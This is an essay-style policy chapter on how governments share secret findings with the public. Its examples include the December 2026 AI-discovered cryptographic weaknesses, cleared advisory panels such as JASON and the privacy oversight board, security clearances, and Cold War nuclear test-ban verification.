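The public learned of the weaknesses in stages, and at first confused them with a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on Monday, November 30. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind some of NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. Anthropic reported that the attack had no practical effect on current systems.

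On Wednesday the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear at the time whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's lattice research. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that it did not. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

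| Who | What they disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, December 2 | AI companies found problems in some cryptography in use; no "immediate and widespread threat" | The companies' names, the algorithms, the nature of the problems |
| NCSC, December 3 | The discovery is new, valid and separate from the lattice research; no immediate threat | The algorithms, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer |
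| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | They made the discoveries; the weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the post-quantum standards | The algorithms, the methods, the exact dates of discovery |

The companies withheld the methods mainly because an attacker could use them, which was also the NSA's reason for hiding test items. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had named the two algorithms its researchers had attacked, which were HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use.

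### The advice to users

The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Under the accompanying guidance, described by Constantin (2026) in *Prince*, operators should list every place they use cryptography and flag several older methods, including most kinds of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web and most cryptocurrency wallets. They could temporarily use two larger elliptic curves, or RSA (an older method based on multiplying large prime numbers) with long keys.

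British advice was calmer. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organizations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. He told the public not to worry about bank accounts and expected automatic updates to protect most people.

*Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presents the NSA as disagreeing with the rest of the US government about whether there was an immediate threat. The two positions are compatible, and the NSA had endorsed both. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack, and equipment bought today may stay in use for years. An organization with long-lived secrets therefore has to act before an attack is practical. The agencies could have prevented much of the confusion by explaining this in the joint statement.

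### How press and markets filled the gap

Journalists and engineers tried to work out what the agencies had omitted. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's lattice paper, a natural guess that the NCSC contradicted the next day. NIST (2026) may have added to the confusion on Thursday by mentioning the reports from Anthropic and the NSA together. It said it was confident in the post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research, but did not describe the other discovery.

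Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic software for the programming language Go, studied the NSA's list of methods to flag. He concluded that two widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that an attack would probably run on ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told engineers to assume that RSA was affected too, but Valsorda thought it still looked safe as a temporary measure. The *Financial Times* later reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, the version used in online finance (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026).

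Valsorda's inference is clever but uncertain. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the methods the NSA told operators to remove was approved for national security systems. The agency might therefore have published much the same list even if nobody had found a weakness. If Valsorda is right, the agencies hid the names of the algorithms for about a day; otherwise, their list led an expert to warn people about the wrong ones.

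Investors sold without waiting to find out. Bitcoin fell about 13 percent on Thursday, to as low as $50,926, and traders' forced sales of cryptocurrencies passed $2.2 billion in 24 hours, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of the selling to the NSA's call. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, puts the fall across cryptocurrencies at $200 billion.

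The fall does not prove that investors misunderstood the warning. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if Valsorda is right, they had good reason to sell. Bitcoin was also already in a long decline. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an estimate that it had lost almost $1.5 trillion in value since its 2025 high. The article also quotes a reassurance from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that Anthropic's research did not break Bitcoin. Coinbase published it before the NSA's warning, so it applied only to the lattice research, but a worried investor could easily have missed that.

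On Saturday the companies and the White House coordinated their statements to calm people. An unnamed official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, "The world is not ending" (*The world is not ending*, 2026). The companies explained in their statement that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The agencies could probably have included both facts on Wednesday without helping an attacker, since the NCSC revealed the first a day later and the NSA was already telling everyone to adopt the standards.

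Naming the safe methods would have been harder. Most encrypted connections rely on a small number of methods, so if officials had declared RSA safe, experts would have immediately suspected elliptic curves. The NSA can describe the test on M more freely, because thousands of products could contain the 40 flaws and ruling out a few products would reveal almost nothing.

### What makes a summary trustworthy

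A summary should include the doubts and disagreements in the secret version, and name the agencies that disagree. The 2017 report on Russian interference did this better than the Iraq white paper. It said that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. It also said that it left out supporting evidence but kept the same conclusions as the secret version. For M, a note about disagreement might read: "One of the three reviewing agencies believes the flaws were easier than average."

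A declassified summary should also include enough detail for outsiders to check the reasoning, if not the facts. The number of people in a study usually reveals very little sensitive information, and CAISI's public reports show that an agency can publish scores without the questions. The cryptography statements included no measure of severity, such as whether an attack would take a week on a rented computer or a century on the world's largest one, so readers could not judge the claim that there was no immediate threat.

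Someone who has read the original and did not write the summary should confirm that the summary is fair. The Senate committee did this for the Iraq white paper, but almost two years too late. A public agency could require an auditor to publish a short opinion alongside each summary. The NCSC provided something close to this in December when Whitehouse called the discovery valid, though he did not say whether British mathematicians had checked it themselves. Anthropic showed its lattice research to a group of outside cryptographers before releasing it. Neither company has announced a similar review of the weaknesses it is withholding.

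Readers can also judge a statement by what its authors do. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the date for switching their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Because the earlier switch is expensive, it is better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously than the wording of their statement. It is also some evidence for their claim that there was no immediate threat, since companies that feared an attack within days would be unlikely to plan to take months.

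A date for releasing more would also help. Once most systems have changed their encryption, naming the old algorithms will do little harm. If officials promised to publish the names then, people could eventually check whether the summary was accurate, so the officials writing it would have a reason to be careful. Neither the agencies nor the companies have announced such a date.

### Whether partial release misleads more than silence

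Critics of partial release hold that officials who cannot publish the evidence should publish nothing, and they can point to all three cases. The Iraq white paper made a weak case for war look strong, early accounts of the bird flu research exaggerated the danger, and the December warnings prompted contradictory guesses.

But if the agencies had stayed silent, the public would still have heard claims from other sources. In 2002 senior officials were already describing Iraq's weapons in speeches, and without a white paper voters would have had only those. In late November 2026, according to Caputo and colleagues, rumors were spreading that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Engineers might also have noticed large companies hurriedly replacing their cryptography, because anyone who connects to a website can see which cryptographic methods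 it offers.

Silence also harms people who could protect themselves. A hospital that keeps patient records for decades needs to know that it should change its encryption soon, even if it never learns which algorithm is weak. The December warnings included that advice. They were much less useful to bitcoin owners, who could not tell whether their coins were at risk and cannot upgrade Bitcoin alone.

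Partial release is most likely to do more harm than silence when the omissions all favor one conclusion. The Iraq white paper left out the doubts and kept the accusations, so a trusting reader became more confident than the evidence justified. The December statements left out the algorithms and methods, which could have made the threat look more or less serious. Readers became confused and some lost money, but the statements did not push them consistently toward one false belief.

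An agency can check a draft for this problem before releasing it. It could give the summary to one group of cleared staff and the full report to another, then ask both how likely it is that M could break into a factory. If the two groups' estimates differ widely, the summary is misleading even if every sentence is true, and the agency needs to restore some of the missing doubts or evidence. If that would expose a secret, the agency should release only the fact that M was tested and the advice that follows from the test.

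## Cleared advisers from outside government

Cleared advisers are people outside the government's permanent staff, often professors or retired officials, who get access to secrets to advise or review. Unlike other readers of a declassified summary, they can compare it with the secret original. They can then tell everyone else whether an agency's conclusion is sound, though they often can't explain why.

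### How outsiders join a panel

Suppose the NSA wants seven outsiders to review its finding that model M is over the threshold. The agency or Congress first writes a charter setting out the panel's task. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most such committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints. They must also meet in public, unless an official closes a meeting for a reason such as protecting secrets. The Act exempts the CIA's committees.

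To get a clearance, each member fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, travel, debts and foreign contacts. Once cleared, members sign a nondisclosure agreement, and security staff "read them in" to any compartment they need, which means explaining what it contains and how to protect it. They read the material in a secure room, without their phones, and leave their notes there when they go.

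The briefing largely determines what the panel can discover. If the NSA shows the members 30 slides, they will learn that M succeeded on 26 of the 40 flaws but not that the testers left a password on the network. To find the password, they would need the attack logs, enough time to read them and a chance to question the testers without a manager present. A charter can guarantee all of this, but if it doesn't, the panel depends on the agency it is reviewing to agree to it.

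### How long clearances take

The closest guide to an outside adviser's wait is the time for defense contractors' employees. The latest figures from ClearanceJobs cover the whole process:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If the NSA chose its panel on January 1, members without a clearance would typically start reading in early September, and M might have a successor by then.

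Official reports can make the wait for a clearance look much shorter than it is. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 57 days for Top Secret cases, the fastest in over a decade, but that figure covers only the investigation and excludes the slowest tenth of cases. A panel may have to wait for its slowest member. If each of seven members has a one-in-ten chance of being in the slowest tenth, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one will be.

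Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* lists five official ways of measuring the wait for a clearance. The government-wide average for a full Top Secret case was 205 days in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. For Secret cases in the same quarter, officials first published 104 days and later 92, without mentioning the change. The backlog at the agency that handles most investigations fell from 259,000 open cases in late 2024 to about 101,000 in early 2026, according to the trade blog post *What DCSA Actually Does*.

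An agency in a hurry will choose people who already have clearances, so its advisers tend to be former officials and longtime contractors. A standing panel would reduce this problem because its members would have a defined duty that justified clearing them, and they could be ready before the next finding arrived.

### Foreign-born researchers

Many leading AI researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

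Researchers who have become American citizens can get a clearance on the same terms as other citizens, and a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify them. But investigators consider whether a foreign government could pressure them through relatives or property abroad. A researcher whose parents live in Beijing may face a longer investigation and a higher chance of refusal.

Noncitizens, even permanent residents of the United States, cannot get a clearance. An agency can give them limited access to classified information for a particular project if they have special expertise and the agency has a compelling need for it. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of their lives, and the access cannot include anything the United States would not release to their own country. For contractors' employees, this access stops at Secret and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence,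 so it would be of little use for reviewing the NNSA's nuclear tests or the NSA's benchmark.

### The lifelong duty to submit writing

Advisers must keep secret for life the classified information they learn. Those who enter an intelligence compartment must also submit any later writing that might draw on what they saw for prepublication review before showing it to anyone without access. Under the standard agreement, the government has 30 working days, about six weeks, to respond.

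The duty can apply even to writing that contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed classified information, but the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Five former officials later challenged the review system, complaining of vague rules and long delays. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021.

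A computer scientist who joined M's panel at 35 might still, at 60, have to submit her papers on hacking tests for review before publication. Her co-authors would have to wait too, in a field where a team delayed by six weeks can lose its claim to a discovery. Some of the best people will refuse to join because of this, and those who accept will find it harder to take part in public debate on the subject they know best.

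### The 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb

Some advisers have had excellent access but have been unable to speak publicly. The General Advisory Committee gave scientific advice to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. In October 1949, weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic test, the committee considered whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

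The eight committee members present unanimously advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it and that it could become an instrument of genocide. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to tie an American decision not to build it to a similar pledge by other countries. The committee also recommended declassifying enough about the bomb for the government to make a public statement of policy.

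President Truman announced in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. The public knew that scientists were considering it, partly because a senator had mentioned it on television, but the committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s. The report's moral argument contained no design secrets, so officials could have published that part and withheld the physics. Voters could have weighed the advice before Truman decided.

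Publication might not have changed the decision. The committee put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, and the United States tested one three years later. Many Americans might have concluded that the Soviet Union would build one too, as it soon did. But they would have known that the government's own experts thought the country could be safe without the weapon.

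### Losing a clearance or a seat

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges concerned his past associations with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A hearing board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission agreed, four to one, in June 1954. Its majority said it based its decision on his character and associations, not his opinions about the bomb. In 2022 the Energy Secretary annulled the decision, finding that the process had been unfair.

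Other advisers could reasonably have concluded that giving unwelcome advice was dangerous. An adviser who loses a clearance loses access to the evidence, and may be unable to read even his own reports. Courts offer little protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that judges should normally leave the merits of a clearance decision to the executive branch.

Outside advisers can still lose their clearances or their positions. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and to suspend clearances at the company where Krebs worked. Three months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed all the members of its advisory committees, including a board that was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies.

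### JASON and the plutonium question

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly professors, who have studied technical questions for the US government since 1960. Most have clearances, and they do much of their work together in the summer. Agencies choose the questions and pay for the studies, but existing members select new members.

Its best-known answer concerns plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium, and officials needed to know when old pits would stop working reliably. Much of the evidence came from secret weapon designs and past nuclear tests. The answer mattered to Congress because the NNSA wanted to build a factory for new pits and design a new warhead.

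In early 2004 the campaign group Nuclear Watch asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to sponsor a law requiring an independent review and an unclassified report (Nuclear Watch, 2006). Congress required the review in its defense bill for fiscal year 2005. JASON had already begun studying the subject and put its preliminary findings in classified reports. In November 2006 the NNSA sent Congress the final study. Its press release, *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006), reported that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. For the others, the laboratories had proposed fixes or were already making them. According to Nuclear Watch, the NNSA had previously accepted a lifetime of 45 years.

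Legislators and campaigners could use the figure without knowing how a pit works. In 2007 an American Physical Society newsletter noted that JASON's study had cast doubt on the need for the new warhead, and Congress refused to fund the warhead that December. The study was one of several reasons, but it gave skeptics a figure from scientists who had seen the evidence.

JASON's advice has helped both critics and supporters of the weapons program, which makes it harder to dismiss the group as either. In a letter, JASON (2019) urged the NNSA to restart pit production as quickly as possible, partly as insurance against aging that scientists did not yet understand.

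JASON's weakness is that its sponsors control its funding. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding JASON after the group refused three new members the agency had proposed. Another Pentagon office took over the funding. In March 2019 the Pentagon moved to end the contract, giving JASON about a month to wind down. The National Nuclear Security Administration gave it a temporary contract, and the Pentagon later resumed its support. JASON survived both times because more than one office wanted its advice.

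Sponsors also control publication. JASON finished a new study of plutonium pits in March 2026, again at Congress's request. The unclassified summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), was marked for the NNSA and its contractors only, and the copy released in July had its findings blacked out. Officials had cited exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers internal advice, rather than the exemption for classified information.

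The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* reports that the NNSA released a readable version on August 7 but kept the full report secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the findings cast doubt on the agency's claim that it urgently needs new pits. Whatever the reason for the redactions, the agency under review was able to delay the release of an unclassified conclusion for more than four months.

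### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with stronger rights to review counterterrorism programs. According to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), its five members come from both parties, need Senate confirmation and cannot work for the executive branch. The board has a legal right to agencies' records and must publish its reports as far as secrecy allows. Its regular reports to Congress must include minority views.

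In January 2014 the board reported on the NSA's collection of phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed seven months earlier. Three members concluded that the law did not authorize the program and that it should end. The board examined the government's examples and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The other two published dissents arguing that the government's reading of the law was reasonable and that the program could still prove useful.

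Readers could therefore see that the members disagreed about the law and about the value of a program that had so far produced few results. The federal appeals court that ruled against the program in 2015 reached the same legal conclusion as the majority. In July 2014 the same board found another large surveillance program mostly lawful and valuable, and it persuaded officials to declassify more than 100 facts for its report on that program.

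But the board did not alert the public to the phone program. It had gained its first full-time chair only days before Snowden's leak and began studying the program only after it. Its reports are good evidence that cleared outsiders can explain a secret program once the public knows about it, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal one.

In January 2025 the Trump administration fired the board's Democratic members. Only one member remained, and the board needs three to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Two of the fired members sued, and in May Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favor. He wrote that unlimited power to remove members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members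 were illegal, judge rules*.

Three D.C. Circuit judges suspended that ruling on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Three months later the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). An AI board built on the same model could lose its quorum just as quickly.

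### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress set up a temporary commission to recommend how the United States should use AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. These executives knew the technology well, but their companies stood to gain from government spending on it.

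The commission held no public meetings in its first year, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which sued for access. The government argued that the commission was not an agency covered by the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Six months later, in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act also applied to the commission.

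Unlike the Freedom of Information Act, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to announce its meetings and publish its papers without waiting for a request. After a federal court ruled that both laws applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the commission met in public and gave thousands of pages to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had sued it. The commission could still close a meeting to discuss classified information. It finished its final report in 2021.

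The commission had an easier task than a panel on M would have, because people could judge most of its policy recommendations from public information. Opening its meetings exposed its reasoning to criticism but could not remove its members' commercial interests.

| Body | Who chooses members | Access to secrets | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | The president | Broad access to the nuclear program | Nothing about its 1949 advice until the 1970s |
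| JASON | Existing members | Detailed material on the sponsor's question | Short summaries, when the sponsor releases them |
| Privacy board | The president, with the Senate's approval | A legal right to agencies' records | Long reports and dissents |
| AI commission | Members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries | Some, for its cleared members | Meetings, records and a final report |

### Proposals for AI in 2025 and 2026

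The NSA's growing role makes outside review more important. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration has not announced a panel of cleared outsiders to check those decisions. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the AI task force that Trump created in October under the Director of National Intelligence is supposed to consult public interest groups, religious organizations and companies. Those groups can offer opinions, but without access they cannot check a model's secret test score.

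The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could assess advanced models and leave the final decision to cleared federal staff. Private organizations run these centers for the government under long-term contracts. The centers take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on government sponsors. The proposal counts their existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage. Those relationships would help with access but make the centers less convincing as a check on the NSA.

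*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a paper from the same organization, proposes a new center at the Commerce Department. The center could recruit from the same pool as AI companies and would serve a civilian department, but its staff would still need the NSA's consent to read the NSA's findings.

Congress is considering a narrower arrangement. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year trial in which the NSA would share threat intelligence with AI developers. The bill would also have the NSA's AI security center open a test-bed where company and university researchers could examine models before release. Researchers could compare their results with any verdicts the agency made public, but the test-bed would not entitle them to see the agency's secret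 scores.

Some companies have their own cleared staff. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Defense Department for classified work. The company's announcement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), promises that cleared engineers will help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". These researchers may notice misuse that no outside panel would hear about. But they work for the company that sells the model, and the announcement gives them no duty to report to the public.

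In December 2026 the NSA was considering using clearances to restrict research. It might require them for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and demand a first look at significant findings, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

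There is a strong case for controlling a method that could break the encryption on millions of computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work. But a clearance requirement would put researchers who can now speak freely under lifelong restrictions and exclude most noncitizens from the work. Fewer experts could then tell the public whether the NSA was exaggerating or underestimating the danger.

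### Whether to trust a verdict nobody can check

The main objection to cleared advisers is that they replace one secret judgment with another. Tech Policy Press contrasts the NSA's role with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where outsiders can eventually examine the criteria or the records. If a panel of seven announces that M's verdict is sound, the public still cannot look at the attack logs and has to trust the panel instead of an agency.

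Whether that is an improvement depends on how readily the panel rejects findings. Suppose a reader thinks a secret finding is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the panel endorses 90 percent of sound findings and 30 percent of unsound ones. Out of 100 findings, it would endorse 45 sound ones and 15 unsound ones, so its approval should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 75 percent. If the panel endorsed every finding, its approval should leave the reader's confidence at 50 percent.

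Outsiders can't measure those rates exactly, but they can learn something about them from a panel's history. JASON contradicted the NNSA's old estimate of pit lifetimes and later supported making new pits. The privacy board condemned one program and mostly approved another. If a panel has never disagreed with its sponsor, the work it reviewed may have been good, but its record gives the public little reason to believe that.

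Mixed membership helps because people with different loyalties are less likely to overlook the same fault. For M, the NSA might choose two members, each party's leaders in Congress two, and a scientific academy one. The seven members' judgments would still not be independent if everyone saw the same slides, so two members should read the raw logs before hearing the agency's explanation.

Published dissents make the verdict more informative. The panel might say: "Five members consider the result sound. Two believe a testing error may explain some of the break-ins." This would not identify any of the 40 flaws. M's developer could ask about the error, and a regulator could run an open test that avoids it, using flaws that have already been repaired.

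A dissent can also leave the public unable to tell who is right. In 2009 JASON found that the government could extend the lives of its nuclear warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence in them, according to Collina's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told Congress that the unclassified summary understated the difficulties. Both sides had seen secret evidence that ordinary readers could not check. Still, legislators knew which point was in dispute and could question both sides about it in a closed hearing.

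The reply to the objection is therefore persuasive only if the panel can see the raw evidence, has members the agency did not choose and can publish its disagreements. The panel's charter should let officials remove secrets but not criticism from the public report, and should give them a deadline of perhaps 30 days. With a delay like the one over JASON's 2026 summary, a warning about M could arrive after M's developer had replaced it.

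## Secret expertise in negotiating and verifying international agreements

Before states agree to limit a weapon, each wants to know how well it could detect cheating by the others. During the Cold War, many of the people who knew the answer worked for governments and could not publish it. Negotiators had to reach terms without revealing too much to the other side, then persuade their own legislators and voters that the terms were safe. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same two problems, with model weights and test items as the secrets.

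### The Rainier test

On September 19, 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb called Rainier in a tunnel in Nevada. The Commission announced the test in advance so that seismic stations could record it, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban would be easy to break if instruments could detect underground explosions only from nearby.

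The next day the *New York Times* reported that the test seemed to have matched the Commission's prediction that nobody would detect it more than a few hundred miles away. But according to the *Reno News & Review*, a station in Alaska 2,300 miles away and laboratories on the other side of the world had recorded it.

I.F. Stone, who published a small newsletter in Washington, had noticed brief reports that the explosion had been detected abroad. In March 1958 the Commission repeated its claim in a public report. Harold Stassen, until recently the president's disarmament adviser, had just told senators that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring stations about 600 miles apart, which would have been too far if the Commission was right. When Stone asked the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, its seismologists told him which stations had picked up the explosion.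 The Commission then corrected the distance to 2,300 miles and called the earlier figure an inadvertent error.

Even if the error was innocent, it helped the Commission, which made nuclear weapons and had a chairman who opposed a ban. Stone could expose the error because the bomb's vibrations weren't secret, even though its design was. Independent testers can similarly expose errors about an AI model that is on sale, but not about an unreleased one.

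Forty years later, open data again contradicted some US officials, who in August 1997 leaked suspicions that Russia had secretly tested a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1997) argued that the leaks were misleading and out of date, because data from international monitors and other unclassified stations showed that the suspected test was an earthquake.

### The Geneva experts

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. After seven weeks, the scientists agreed that a control system was feasible. It would have about 170 stations on land and 10 on ships, and would identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. Inspectors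 would visit the sites of doubtful events.

The public had to wait for these details. In July, a member of the British Parliament asked about progress, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan replied that it would not be right to go beyond the agreed communiqués (Hansard 1958, the record of Parliament's debates).

The experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on a single explosion, Rainier. They planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement that instruments registered. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so instruments all around it should first register a push, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others.

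In October 1958 the United States exploded more bombs underground in the Hardtack II series. The shocks were weaker than the experts had expected for bombs of that size, and the first movement was harder to pick out. American scientists concluded that the proposed network would work well only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. James Fisk, who had led the Western team, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

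Macmillan told Parliament in January 1959 that the two Western governments had given the Soviet representatives the discouraging information and suggested that experts study it (Hansard (1959)). But Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans of looking for a way out, and when scientists from both sides met again that autumn, they could not agree. At a later meeting in Washington, recorded by the State Department, an official wanted to start drafting a public white paper on the problem but delay its release.

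The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Richards and Zavales note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues in monitoring a complete ban had all appeared by 1963.

The Geneva experts showed that adversaries can agree on technical facts when both can do the physics. But their report included a precise figure based on very little evidence, and the side that later found the error appeared to be acting in bad faith. An AI test score written into an agreement is likely to cause the same trouble within months, because testers keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. The agreement would need a procedure for revising the score, and both sides would need to run the new tests themselves.

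### Carter's disclosure about satellites

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their long-range missiles, and each used satellites to count the other's missiles. The agreement referred to "national technical means of verification", so neither government had to mention satellites. The Soviet government knew about the American satellites, which the American government had never officially disclosed to its own citizens.

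In a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on October 1, 1978, President Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States used photoreconnaissance satellites. He was negotiating a second missile agreement and would need the Senate's approval. According to the National Security Archive (2007), the need to persuade parts of the public that the United States could monitor Soviet compliance prompted the disclosure. The Nixon administration had considered making it in 1972.

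Carter released very little information. Three days before the speech, the National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) told staff that no other security rule would change. They still could not admit that the office, which ran the satellites, existed. The government kept that secret until 1992.

Carter's disclosure corresponds roughly to the fact of the test, one of the five parts of an AI finding. Supporters of the agreement could now say in public how the government would check it. Voters still could not judge whether a satellite would spot a particular kind of missile, so they had to trust officials and the senators who had seen more of the classified information. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept the Senate from voting on the agreement, so no one learned whether the disclosure would have been enough to win approval.

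A government defending an AI agreement could similarly announce that it can find hidden data centers from the heat they give off, without revealing how small a data center must be to escape detection.

### How an information barrier works

Satellites can count missiles but cannot tell whether an object in a sealed container is a real warhead. An inspector could find out by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead is built. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. It works in five steps:

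1. The two sides agree on what a genuine item must show, for example weapons-grade plutonium above a minimum mass.
2. The host places the container next to a detector, which records the energies of the radiation coming out.
3. A computer in a shielded box compares the record with the agreed threshold, or with a template, meaning a stored record of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.
4. The box turns on a green light for yes or a red one for no.
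5. The box erases the measurement.

Thresholds are simpler than templates, but a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass a threshold test. Comparing the lump with a template would show that it isn't a warhead, but the inspector has to believe that the template was made from a real one. The inspector might therefore choose the warhead for the template at random from missiles on duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence.

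Yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector can keep changing the question. An inspector who asks whether a warhead contains more than 4 kilograms of plutonium, then more than 3, then more than 3.5, will soon know the mass. The two sides therefore have to agree on the question in advance.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones, but its inspectors come from many countries and were not allowed to see the plutonium's shape or exact composition. The partners set thresholds, including a maximum of one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, a mixture typical of weapons. In 2000, American scientists demonstrated a device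 to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. The partners drafted a model agreement, but neither country submitted any plutonium for inspection under it.

### Why each side distrusts the device

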